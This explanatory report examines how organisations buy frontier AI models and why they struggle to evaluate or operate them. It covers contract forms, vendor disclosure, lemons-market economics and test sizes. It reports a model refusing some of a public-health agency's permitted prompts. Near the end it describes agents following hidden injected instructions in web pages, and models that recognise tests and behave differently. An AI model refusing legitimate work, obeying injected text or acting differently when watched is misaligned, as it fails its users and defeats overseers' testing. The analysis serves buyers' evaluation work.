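# Buying frontier AI without the expertise to evaluate or operate it

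## What does a buyer of frontier AI receive, and what stays with the developer?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. General-purpose means that the same model can draft a letter, write software or summarise an intelligence report. The developer is the company that trains the model, which means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well and answers people roughly as the company wants. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer.

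Almost every organisation that uses a frontier model pays for access to someone else's. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, cites Stanford researchers who found that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier. Corporate investment in AI passed $250 billion in 2024, and the computing power used to train notable models doubles about every five months. Few ministries, hospitals or banks could keep up with that, and the US military does not try to. It buys from the same companies as everyone else. Amelia Williams of the consultancy Trilateral Research writes in Observer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together account for 88 percent of companies' use of large language models.

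US federal agencies had committed $7.2 billion to AI contracts by 2026, up from $675 million in 2024, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. (Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* gives $355 million for 2024, but the 966 percent rise that both pieces report only fits the higher figure.) The contracts' potential value rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion, with the Department of Defense accounting for about $90 billion of that. These totals cover AI of every kind, and potential value is the most agencies could spend under the contracts, which they may never do. Michael Garland, a US procurement lawyer, reports that 3.4 million government users had gained access to AI tools through government-wide deals by May 2026, slightly more than the estimated federal workforce. Brookings cites a forecast of $3.3 trillion in worldwide AI spending for 2027, a third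 more than in 2026. Over half of the worldwide spending in 2026 goes to infrastructure and only about 18 percent to software.

### Why a model is unlike ordinary software

A large language model learns patterns from an enormous body of text rather than following rules written by a programmer, so a tester cannot check each rule against a specification, as they could with payroll software. Nor can people tell how the model will behave by reading its weights. Models can therefore give answers that diverge from what their trainers wanted, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes in a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. The danger grows when the model works as an agent, using tools to take actions such as running code or changing records with little supervision.

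Even a willing developer can tell a buyer only so much about how a frontier model will behave. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, calls the behaviour of these models "often difficult to predict, even for developers". The developer does know more than the buyer, because it has watched the training and run many more tests. It usually publishes some of the results in a system card, a document on the model's capabilities and risks. But it has no complete specification of the model to give the buyer.

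The same question can also get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A few successful trials are therefore weak evidence that a model is reliable. If a model fails at a task once in 200 attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, a buyer who tries it 100 times has about a 61 percent chance of seeing no failures.

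Unlike a payroll vendor, which can test its software on payroll, a frontier AI developer sells a model with too many uses to test them all. It cannot try the model on every benefits office's letters or every hospital's discharge notes, so the buyer is often the first to use the model for the job that matters to it.

The product also keeps changing. Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5 by June 2026, and within months its cloud distributor's documentation also listed versions 5.1 and 5.2. The weights of most frontier models normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, so GAO's description of AI systems as continuously learning from experience is misleading for these models. Between releases, the outputs a buyer sees can still change because the developer or vendor can alter the instructions and filters around the model.

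### The forms of purchase

The vendor is whoever sells the system to the buyer. It may be the developer, a reseller, or a firm that builds its own product on the developer's model. What the buyer gets depends heavily on the form of the purchase.

With a chat subscription, employees type into the vendor's website or app. With API access, the buyer's own software sends requests through an interface (the API) to a model that usually runs on someone else's computers. A cloud company can also host the model and sell access to it alongside its other services. Some governments run a model on a network cut off from the public internet. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them.

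Many buyers never choose a model, because a vendor adds an AI feature to software they already use or were buying for another purpose. GAO found, for example, that when the US General Services Administration acquired a program for tracking building maintenance, the vendor included a customer-service chatbot that the agency had not required. The most outsourced arrangement is a fully managed service, in which a proxy operator runs the system for the buyer and delivers the results. The proxy operator may be a vendor, a contractor or an integrator, which is a firm that connects a model to the buyer's data, software and procedures.

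Control has several layers. Besides the weights there are the instructions, a standing text that the model receives before each request. Safeguards include training that makes the model refuse certain requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Logs record what users asked and what the model replied. Individual contracts differ, but the usual division is this:

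| Form of purchase | Who holds the weights | Who sets instructions and safeguards | Who can change the model | Who sees the logs | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat subscription | Developer | Developer; buyer can add some instructions | Developer | Developer; buyer's administrators on some plans | Developer; buyer can stop using it |
| API access | Developer | Buyer writes instructions; developer sets safeguards | Developer; buyer picks among the versions on offer | Buyer; developer, as its terms allow | Developer; buyer can cut its own connection |
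| Model hosted by a cloud company | Cloud company holds a copy | Buyer writes instructions; developer and cloud company set safeguards | Developer supplies versions; cloud company installs them | Buyer; cloud company for some models | Cloud company; developer, by withdrawing the model; buyer, for itself |
| Closed government network | Buyer or its hosting partner holds a copy | Developer, through training; buyer or partner for the rest | Developer supplies versions; buyer or partner installs them | Buyer; sometimes its partner | Buyer or partner |
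| Open weights on the buyer's machines | Buyer | Buyer, on top of the developer's training | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |
| AI feature in existing software | Developer or cloud company | Software vendor and developer | Software vendor or developer | Software vendor; sometimes developer | Software vendor; buyer, if there is a setting for it |
| Fully managed service | Depends on how the proxy operator obtains the model | Proxy operator, within the developer's safeguards | Developer makes versions; proxy operator chooses among them | Proxy operator; buyer, as the contract provides | Proxy operator; developer, if it hosts the model |

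The terms in the cloud row can vary by model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells several developers' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither prompts nor answers. But when Claude Fable 5 arrived, buyers could use it on Bedrock only if they let AWS keep their data and share it with the model's developer, Anthropic, according to the June 2026 text of AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic's stated reason for keeping data was to study and block jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted in InfoQ (2026), objected that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between companies and developers.

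Within a few months, AWS changed who can read buyers' prompts, and no buyer had any part in the change. A later version of AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, may have its own staff review them, and passes nothing to the developer. The developer still requires the review. A buyer whose account forbids retention gets an error when it calls the model, unless it has an exemption. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* warns that AWS can also cut a buyer off from any model if the buyer breaks the terms or fails to answer AWS's enquiries, which go to the email address on the account.

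On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it received the order at 5:21 that afternoon and had to disable both models abruptly for all customers to comply. It disagreed with the order, but customers still lost access. Its other models stayed available, and AWS's later documentation treats Fable 5 as on sale, so the interruption was temporary. A buyer with the weights on its own machines would have had a legal problem that day, but its system would have kept running.

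A closed network can give the buyer that kind of independence. Since March 2025 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that runs on Anthropic's partners' platforms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor into the deployed model and no direct view of how the department uses it. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot intervene. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare was a contract term that it had no technical means to enforce. Google sells a similar arrangement, in which its Gemini models can run fully disconnected on hardware that Google supplies (Sambi, 2026). Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed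 Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, Google provides copies of current versions and updates, and the customer must install them unless it pays Google to operate the installation.

Even in classified work, the developer may keep the controls. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only arrangement in which OpenAI runs the safeguards, updates the classifiers, and keeps security-cleared staff involved, including forward-deployed engineers, who work inside the buyer's organisation. OpenAI presents this as better protection against misuse than a usage policy alone, and it may well be. But it also makes the department depend on OpenAI for the daily running of its system, although the department had kept another developer out of that work entirely.

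### Two gaps

Buyers can have two kinds of gap, one in evaluation and one in operation. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do, how often it fails and how it behaves. A buyer has an evaluation gap when it cannot judge, from its own tests or anyone else's, whether a system is good and safe enough for the work in question. (The International AI Safety Report uses "evaluation gap" differently, to mean the failure of benchmark scores to predict real-world performance.) A buyer has an operation gap when it cannot run the system properly, correct it when it goes wrong, or stop it without serious damage to its own work.

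The US government's use of Claude shows each gap without the other. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version, and the model refused some of its prompts. Judging this was easy: a refusal is visible, and the agency knew what its mission required. Fixing it was another matter. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had to work with outside partners and the government before the agency could use the model as its work demanded. On this point the CDC had an operation gap and no evaluation gap. (A fluent but wrong answer about a disease would have been harder to spot than a refusal.)

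The Department of War was in nearly the opposite position. Anthropic could not access the department's copy of the model, and the department could replace it. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that the swap itself would take minutes. But the department could not look inside the model to see how it would behave in a case nobody had tried. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, citing the company's knowledge of the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The department had the opportunity to test models before deployment, according to an Anthropic appeals court filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). But controlling its copy of the model did not help the department determine whether Amodei was right.

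The department's risk memorandum relied on a backdoor that does not exist, but this is weak evidence of its ignorance, because the court concluded that the government's real aim was to punish Anthropic for its public criticism.

 (Read "It would be" for "I would be" in that last sentence.)

A buyer can also have controls that it doesn't know how to use. One that runs open weights on its own machines has every power in the table, but may employ nobody who can install an update safely or notice that a safeguard has stopped working. Its operation gap can be wider than that of a chat subscriber, who has far less to run. British engineers and officials use the term "intelligent customer" for a buyer with enough in-house competence to specify, supervise and accept work that others do. Such a buyer needs enough skill to judge the system and to direct whoever operates it.

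Stopping the use of a system is also harder than switching it off. According to Scientific American, the Pentagon would need much longer to retrain the people who had come to rely on Claude than to replace the model. Garland adds that a model an agency has fine-tuned (trained further for its own purposes) on one company's platform cannot run on another's. A buyer is locked in when changing vendors is so difficult that it stays despite better alternatives, and its power to switch the system off is then worth less.

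## Can a buyer rely on what the vendor says about a system?

A buyer that cannot judge a frontier system for itself will usually start by asking the vendor, which knows more about the system but also wants to sell it. Economists have worked on this problem since 1970, when George Akerlof published *The Market for "Lemons"*, a paper about used cars. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon, meaning a car with hidden faults, but the buyer does not, so the buyer offers what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer even less. In the extreme case no good cars are sold, although some buyers would gladly pay what a good car is worth.

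Someone who buys a defective car finds out by driving it, but buyers cannot judge the quality of some goods even after using them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni named these credence goods in 1973. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, because the patient feels much the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased.

Some qualities of a frontier model are easier for a buyer to check than others. An official can judge a draft letter by reading it, but can't tell whether a summary of a 400-page case file omits a crucial page without reading the file. Knowing whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page is harder still, because an agent with this weakness behaves like any other until it reads such a page. Safety is mostly a credence quality, one that buyers struggle to judge even after using the system, because safe and unsafe systems look alike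 on most days.

### A worked example

Suppose that a vendor can supply a safe system or an unsafe one, with these values (the units could be thousands of dollars):

| System | Worth to the buyer | Cost to the vendor | Gain from a sale, shared between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Unsafe | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The problem is worse with AI than with Akerlof's cars, because the quality of those cars is fixed, while an AI vendor chooses how much to spend on safety. If buyers cannot tell the two systems apart, both sell at the same price, and at any price a vendor earns 30 more by supplying the unsafe one. Every vendor therefore cuts safety, and buyers, expecting this, refuse to pay more than 40. At that price a vendor would lose 20 on every safe system it sold, so vendors supply only the unsafe one, and the gain from each sale drops from 40 to 10.

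Buyers in this example pay 40 for a system worth 40, so they aren't cheated, but they lose the chance to buy a safe one. Real buyers may be less shrewd, in which case they pay for safety and don't get it.

Some vendors might build the safe system anyway, out of conscience or because a regulator requires it. If buyers believe that a share s of the systems on sale are safe, they will pay up to 40 + 60s, which covers the cost of a safe system only when s is at least one third. Below that share, vendors lose money on safe systems.

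Now give the buyer a test that catches an unsafe system with probability d and never rejects a safe one. The price is 80, and the vendor has already spent its money by the time of the test, so a rejected system is a dead loss. A vendor with a safe system earns 80 − 60 = 20. A vendor with an unsafe system earns 80(1 − d) − 30 on average. Honesty pays when

20 ≥ 80(1 − d) − 30, which means d ≥ 30/80, or 37.5 percent.

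A test that misses six out of ten unsafe systems can still be enough, because a vendor that expects the test does better by building a safe system.

This result depends on several assumptions. If the vendor could avoid the cost of a system it fails to sell, the test would have to catch 60 percent of unsafe systems. Developers do most of their safety work before the sale, so the lower figure is probably more accurate for frontier models. If the buyer bargains the price down to 60, the test must catch half of the unsafe systems, because the vendor loses less from a rejection. If the test sometimes rejects safe systems, its catch rate must exceed its false-alarm rate by 37.5 percentage points. The vendor must also expect most of its customers to run the test. If only half do, the test must catch 75 percent of unsafe systems, and if only a third do, cheating is profitable even when the test is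 perfect.

Rare failures are the main difficulty. If a fault occurs once in 200 attempts, a buyer who runs 100 trials has about a 39 percent chance of seeing it at least once, just above the 37.5 percent threshold. If it occurs once in 10,000 attempts, the chance falls to about 1 percent. The buyer would then need about 4,700 trials to reach the threshold, and someone able to recognise the failure when it occurred.

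### Reputation, repeat business, warranties and competition

Akerlof pointed to guarantees and brand names as ways sellers win trust, and he did not think that every market with hidden quality collapses. Anyone who buys software from a large company relies on something similar. These remedies work well for faults that show up soon and often, but much less well for rare or delayed harms.

Repeat business makes honesty more profitable only if the buyer is likely enough to find out when a vendor cuts safety. Suppose the vendor sells the buyer a system every year at 80 and values each year's profit at 90 percent of the previous year's. An honest vendor earns 20 a year, which is worth 200 in total. A vendor that cuts safety earns 50 a year until the buyer finds out and leaves. The two strategies are equally profitable if the buyer has a one-in-six chance of finding out each year. If the chance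 is one in fifty, cutting safety is worth about 424, more than twice as much as honesty.

Reputation gives a vendor more to lose from a failure, because everyone who hears about it may take their business elsewhere. But people have to notice the failure and trace it to the vendor. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), an article on Stanford's AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, so some failures do become public. It adds that many are hard to reproduce and analyse because outputs vary with the context and phrasing of a request. A developer can then plausibly blame the way a customer used the system.

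The public record of the large developers gives limited support to the idea that reputation keeps them careful. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI companies on safety, and none got more than a C+ in its latest index, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The evaluators also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. A campaigning organisation may grade harshly, and a weaker commitment does not necessarily make a product less safe. Still, buyers had no highly graded developer to choose. Three developers account for most companies' use of language models, so a mediocre grade does them little harm when their rivals have one too.

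With a warranty, the vendor promises to compensate the buyer if the system turns out to be unsafe. A vendor with a safe system can promise this cheaply because it expects never to pay, so the offer is some evidence of quality. The warranty cancels the 30 that a vendor gains by cutting safety only if the compensation, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is at least 30. If the chance is one in ten, the vendor must promise 300. If it is one in a thousand, the vendor must promise 30,000, or 375 times the price of the system. A small integrator would go bankrupt before paying that much, so the promise would not deter it. Delay weakens the warranty further, since the vendor may have closed, or replaced the model several times, before the harm appears. The buyer's own data, instructions and staff also affect what goes wrong, so even an honest vendor has good reason to refuse so large a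 promise.

Competition works for qualities that buyers can compare, such as price and speed. In the worked example it does harm, because a vendor that skimps on safety can always undercut one that doesn't. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out a cleverer version of the argument in 1981. The vendor with the safest system has an incentive to prove it. Once it does, buyers take the other vendors' silence as a bad sign, so the next safest vendor also discloses, and so on until only the vendor with the least safe system stays silent. This requires that vendors can prove their claims, that buyers can follow the proof, and that vendors have no other reason to stay silent. The evidence on what vendors disclose is discouraging on all three points.

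### What vendors write when governments ask

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023, asks vendors to fill in an AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions on matters such as the system's purpose, training data and performance. More than 300 public bodies use it. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored each form on a three-point scale, where the lowest score means little or no relevant information.

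Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images" without saying what the images showed. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, though 18 of them mentioned some measure of performance.

Even the numbers were hard to use. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A city can do little with that unless it knows what questions the vendor asked, how it decided which answers were right, and whether the wrong ones were harmless slips or false statements about who qualifies for housing. None of the vendors reported results on a publicly available dataset, so a city could not compare two products from their forms. Asked about performance, another vendor reported a 70 to 90 percent cut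 in the time needed to write a report, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

A vendor can claim "90% accuracy" just as easily whether its system is safe or unsafe. The claim helps a buyer tell the two apart only if the vendor is likely to face consequences for a false one, for instance because the buyer can rerun the test. The buyer can't do that if the form lists no dataset, method or version number. In its review, the coalition mostly checks whether a form is complete and leaves each government to judge the answers.

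Kuehnert and colleagues say vendors hold back in large part because what they write on the form may become public. The coalition publishes many of the completed forms in a searchable register, and vendors assume that anything they write to a US government may be released under public-records law. One said its answers "could get right into your competitor's hands", and another described its methods as "our edge". Small firms without lawyers were especially wary.

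Other vendors did not have the information. Many build their products on a model from a larger developer, which has not told them what data it used or how the model works inside. These vendors said they were unable, rather than unwilling, to disclose those details. If a vendor is worried about competitors, the buyer can agree to keep the details confidential, but that does not help when the vendor has never seen them. Only the developer can supply them, and the buyer may have no contract with it.

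Vendors also use the register to advertise. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Some buyers encourage this. A finance specialist at a city said in an interview that they cared only about how the product solved the problem, not about the programming. This undermines the argument that buyers can identify a bad vendor by what it leaves out. A blank answer may mean that the system is poor, a lawyer was cautious, a supplier wouldn't provide information, or the marketing department didn't understand the question, and the buyer can't tell which.

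Kuehnert and colleagues nevertheless think the forms are worth having because they start a conversation. If a vendor writes that performance depends on the use case, the agency can respond by describing its own. If a vendor says it controls bias through mandatory human review, the agency can ask who reviews the outputs, how long they get for each, and how often they overrule the system. A privacy specialist at one city said that a vendor had answered imperfectly but openly because it felt safe in the relationship and knew that the form "wasn't a 'gotcha'". The researchers see the form as a shared vocabulary that helps the two sides reach better answers later.

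This is plausible, but the support for it comes from interviews with people who had already joined a disclosure initiative, and vendors outside the coalition may well disclose less. The researchers did not measure whether agencies that used the forms this way got better systems. A conversation also helps only buyers who know what to ask next, and an agency with no technical staff may read "mandatory human review" and feel reassured.

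The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone, but to combine the forms with pilots, testing and independent audits. They also suggest that governments tell each other how past purchases turned out. Sharing could let even weak tests give vendors a reason to be honest. In the worked example, ten governments each test a system before buying, and all ten refuse it if any one of them finds a fault. Each test then needs to catch an unsafe system only about 5 percent of the time for the vendor to be better off telling the truth, provided that the tests do not all miss the same fault and rarely reject a safe system.

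### What frontier developers publish

Since so many vendors depend on the developers for information, it matters what the developers make public. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, covering how they built their main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Among the largest frontier developers, Anthropic got 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. (Anthropic's score appears as 43 elsewhere in the paper.)

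The drop from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change, because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine carried over unchanged. But other evidence also suggests a decline. The number of companies that agreed to report on themselves fell from 14 to seven. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

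Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported this edition as current in October 2026, and it rightly notes that the score measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is. The scores also cover models on sale in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which their developers have since replaced with newer ones.

For a buyer worried about safety, the average matters less than what each company disclosed about risk. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason, which is that capability scores help to sell a model, while a published risk can come up later in a lawsuit. One would expect this pattern when companies compete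 on the qualities that buyers can see.

Outsiders also can't easily check the capability scores. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat their tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions may have memorised the answers, in which case its score is a poor guide to how it will do on new work.

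Reputation seems to have some effect here. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle of the index. The index team infers that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but see little reward for a good one. Even a middle ranking is not secure. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year.

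The best evidence that customer demand increases disclosure comes from companies that sell mainly to other businesses. Three of them, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, took the top three places in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. On questions about data, computing power and other inputs, the four business-focused companies averaged around five times as many points as the rest. Business customers take on some of a model's risk, so they have reason to ask for disclosure. But four companies make a small sample, and the fourth, Amazon, scored only 39. None of the top three is among the developers that dominate corporate use of language models. A buyer that wants a frontier model currently has to accept less disclosure than IBM offers.

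Developers disclose even less about agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, using public information up to the end of 2025. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found no public information for 135 of the 240 items. For 25 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests. Developers had published capability scores for nine agents, often without any safety results.

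Agents sold to organisations did worst, with information missing for 66 percent of the safety items, against 44 percent for chat products. Companies that sell these agents tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates. HubSpot, for instance, says an outside firm did penetration testing (attempts to break in) on its Breeze agents, but it publishes neither the method nor the results. A data security certificate is worth having, but it does not cover whether the agent will delete the wrong customer records.

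Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own, so a missing item doesn't prove that the developer skipped the work. A large customer can ask for unpublished results in confidence, but small customers have less leverage. Most of the companies did not reply even to the researchers, who gave them four weeks to correct their entries.

### System cards as evidence

A system card is usually the most detailed document a buyer can get about a frontier model without signing anything. The card for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, reports tests of how well the agent resists jailbreaks, how often it makes things up, how fairly it treats different groups, and whether it could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A buyer can learn much more from a card like this than from most FactSheets, including which dangers the developer looked for and which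 known weaknesses remain.

A buyer can reasonably give more weight to the unflattering results a developer reports about its own model, because a developer gains by exaggerating strengths and usually loses by inventing faults. For example, Anthropic's chief executive told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He was criticizing his own product to a large customer, which is some reason to believe him, though not a conclusive one, since the company also objected to that use. The developer also decides which tests to run and which to report, so the absence of a reported fault is weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

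Much of a system card concerns dangers to the public, such as whether the model would help someone build a weapon. A benefits office also needs to know how often the model misstates the rules on housing support, which the developer has probably never tested. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could not have learned from an overall refusal rate which of its own prompts Claude would refuse. If a card reports that a model gave false answers to 2 percent of a set of general questions, the rate on a hospital's discharge notes could be lower or many times higher.

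The buyer's system also differs from the one described in the card. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, an essay by an AI evaluation research group, lists what can come between a model and its users: a reseller's filters, an integrator's document search, and the agency's own instructions and access rules. Each can change how the system behaves. The problem is worse for agents, because much of the danger comes from the tools and permissions around the model. Only four of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index had a card that covered the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A firm that builds a business agent on one of these developers' models can pass on the developer's card, but that card describes tests of a different product. Neither the firm nor its customers can write a card for the agent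 alone, because the firm cannot foresee every use and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

Asking vendors for more documentation only partly helps. US federal rules already call for system cards or similar documents from vendors of language models, and TAIRC argues that an agency can receive hundreds of pages and still not know which version and configuration produced the results in them. It is more useful to request a dated record that ties each result to the exact system on offer and describes the test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Having to supply such a record makes it risky for a vendor to exaggerate.

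Even an accurate record goes out of date. A hospital that approved Claude Fable 5 based on its card would need to reassess the system before moving to version 5.1 or 5.2. It would also need to do so if the instructions or filters around the model changed, which may happen without a new card.

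## How well can a buyer test a model, before purchase and after each update?

A buyer that doubts a vendor's record can run its own test, and for some jobs this is feasible. Suppose a benefits office wants a model to draft replies to people who ask about housing support. The office has thousands of old enquiries, staff who know the rules, and a fair idea of how a wrong answer could harm an applicant, but it may not have anyone who can turn these into a test and interpret the result.

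### Building the test

The office first has to define the task so narrowly that two people would agree on whether the model had done it. A caseworker can mark whether an answer "states the applicant's entitlement correctly and cites the right rule", but "helps with housing enquiries" is too vague to mark. Writing such a definition takes people who do the work and people who know what these systems can do, and technical staff are often scarce. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that they had struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor for a claims system because they lacked technical experts. The Pentagon began funding Maven, a program that looks for potential targets in imagery, without well-defined requirements, and officials found that they couldn't hold vendors to their deliverables.

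The office should next draw test cases at random from last year's enquiries, including those with misspellings and missing pages, and have caseworkers write down the right outcome before they see any model's answer. It can add rare and difficult cases, but should score them separately so that the average still reflects a normal week. This step needs someone who understands sampling and someone with the authority to use applicants' personal data.

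Test cases that are too alike will hide faults. Officials at FEMA, the US disaster agency, found that a model for spotting damage in aerial images had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. They also expected it to do worse on regions unlike those in its training images, which a test on familiar regions would not reveal.

The White House budget office tells US agencies to test with data that the vendor cannot access and that closely resembles live data. A vendor that has seen the test cases can tune its system to them. Testing a hosted model sends each case to the computers of whoever hosts the model, so a case is secret only until it is first used. A buyer that plans to test again should keep some cases out of the first run.

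The managers who will answer for the mistakes should set the pass mark before they see any results. To do so, they need to know how well the office does now. If caseworkers get 4 percent of letters wrong, a model that gets 3 percent wrong may be an improvement, unless its mistakes are more serious. The office might tolerate clumsy wording in one letter out of 20 but want fewer than one in 1,000 to wrongly deny someone support. Each kind of mistake needs its own pass mark, and the stricter one determines how large the test must be.

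Scoring takes the most time. Ideally, two caseworkers mark each reply without knowing which vendor's model wrote it. If they often disagree, the definition of the task is still too loose. At five minutes a reply, marking 3,000 replies takes one person 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. Another language model can do the marking, but only if staff have compared its marks with their own on a few hundred replies, including plenty of bad ones.

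To compare vendors fairly, the office should give every model the same cases and put the same effort into writing each one's instructions, which takes some engineering skill. It should then pilot the best one on live enquiries, with a caseworker checking every reply before it goes out. A pilot can reveal that staff approve drafts without reading them, which testing on old enquiries cannot. Maven's officials gave several vendors small contracts and tried their systems before committing to larger ones. A pilot is only worth running if managers are prepared to cancel the project. The Department of Veterans Affairs did so in January 2023, when it dropped a system that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. The system had not improved on existing tools enough to justify its cost.

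Public benchmark scores can help a buyer draw up a shortlist. But like the results in a system card, they come from someone else's tasks and set-up, and the model may have memorised the questions. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards body, told GAO that well-defined universal tests for AI do not exist because the services vary so much. A model that scores three points higher than another on a law exam could easily do worse on housing rules.

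### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the model fails on each case with probability p, and the cases are independent. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 percent, a clean run is good evidence that the true rate is lower than p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n trials with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For an office that sends 50,000 letters a year, this means:

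| Trials, all clean | Highest failure rate still plausible | Bad letters a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 500 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |

If one trial fails, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, so the office would need around 4,700 trials, with no other failure, to support a rate below one in 1,000. If the marker overlooks one serious error in five, the office would need 3,750 trials with no recorded failures, instead of 3,000, to support the same rate.

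The worked example with safe and unsafe systems showed that a fairly weak test can be enough to keep a vendor honest. A buyer needs a far larger test before relying on the system for work where errors do serious harm.

Comparing two good models is also expensive. To tell 90 percent accuracy from 93 percent, the number of cases for each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 0.03² ≈ 1,350.

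The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a false difference to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The formula assumes that each model is tested on different cases. If both models answer the same cases, only those where one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. If that happens on 7 percent of cases, about 600 cases in total are enough.

Many buyers will test on far fewer questions. A model that gets 90 out of 100 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 83 to 94 percent, so a buyer who picks it over one that gets 87 right is mostly guessing.

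All of this assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the work the model will do. If an integrator generates 3,000 questions from 30 templates, the test may be little more informative than one with 30 questions.

### Agents and attackers

An agent that handles a whole case is much harder to test than a model that drafts a letter. One trial may take hours and needs a realistic copy of the buyer's records, so that mistakes do no damage. Few buyers could run 3,000 of them. Testing single steps is easier but can mislead. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time will complete a 200-step job without an error about 82 percent of the time, and at 99 percent per step the figure is 13 percent. Real agents notice and repair some of their own errors, so these figures may be too low, but a buyer can only find out how well an agent recovers by running it on whole cases.

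The statistics above don't apply to deliberate attacks. They describe failures that occur at random, while an attacker looks for an input that works and then reuses it. A model that has ignored the hidden instructions in 3,000 web pages may still follow those in the next page if an attacker has studied the model and written that page to exploit it. Buyers can hire testers to attack the system before criminals do. This gives them a list of the weaknesses the testers found in the time available, but no failure rate.

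### Models that recognise a test

A test is also misleading if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness." *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that frontier models, when asked whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use, answer correctly much more often than they would by guessing.

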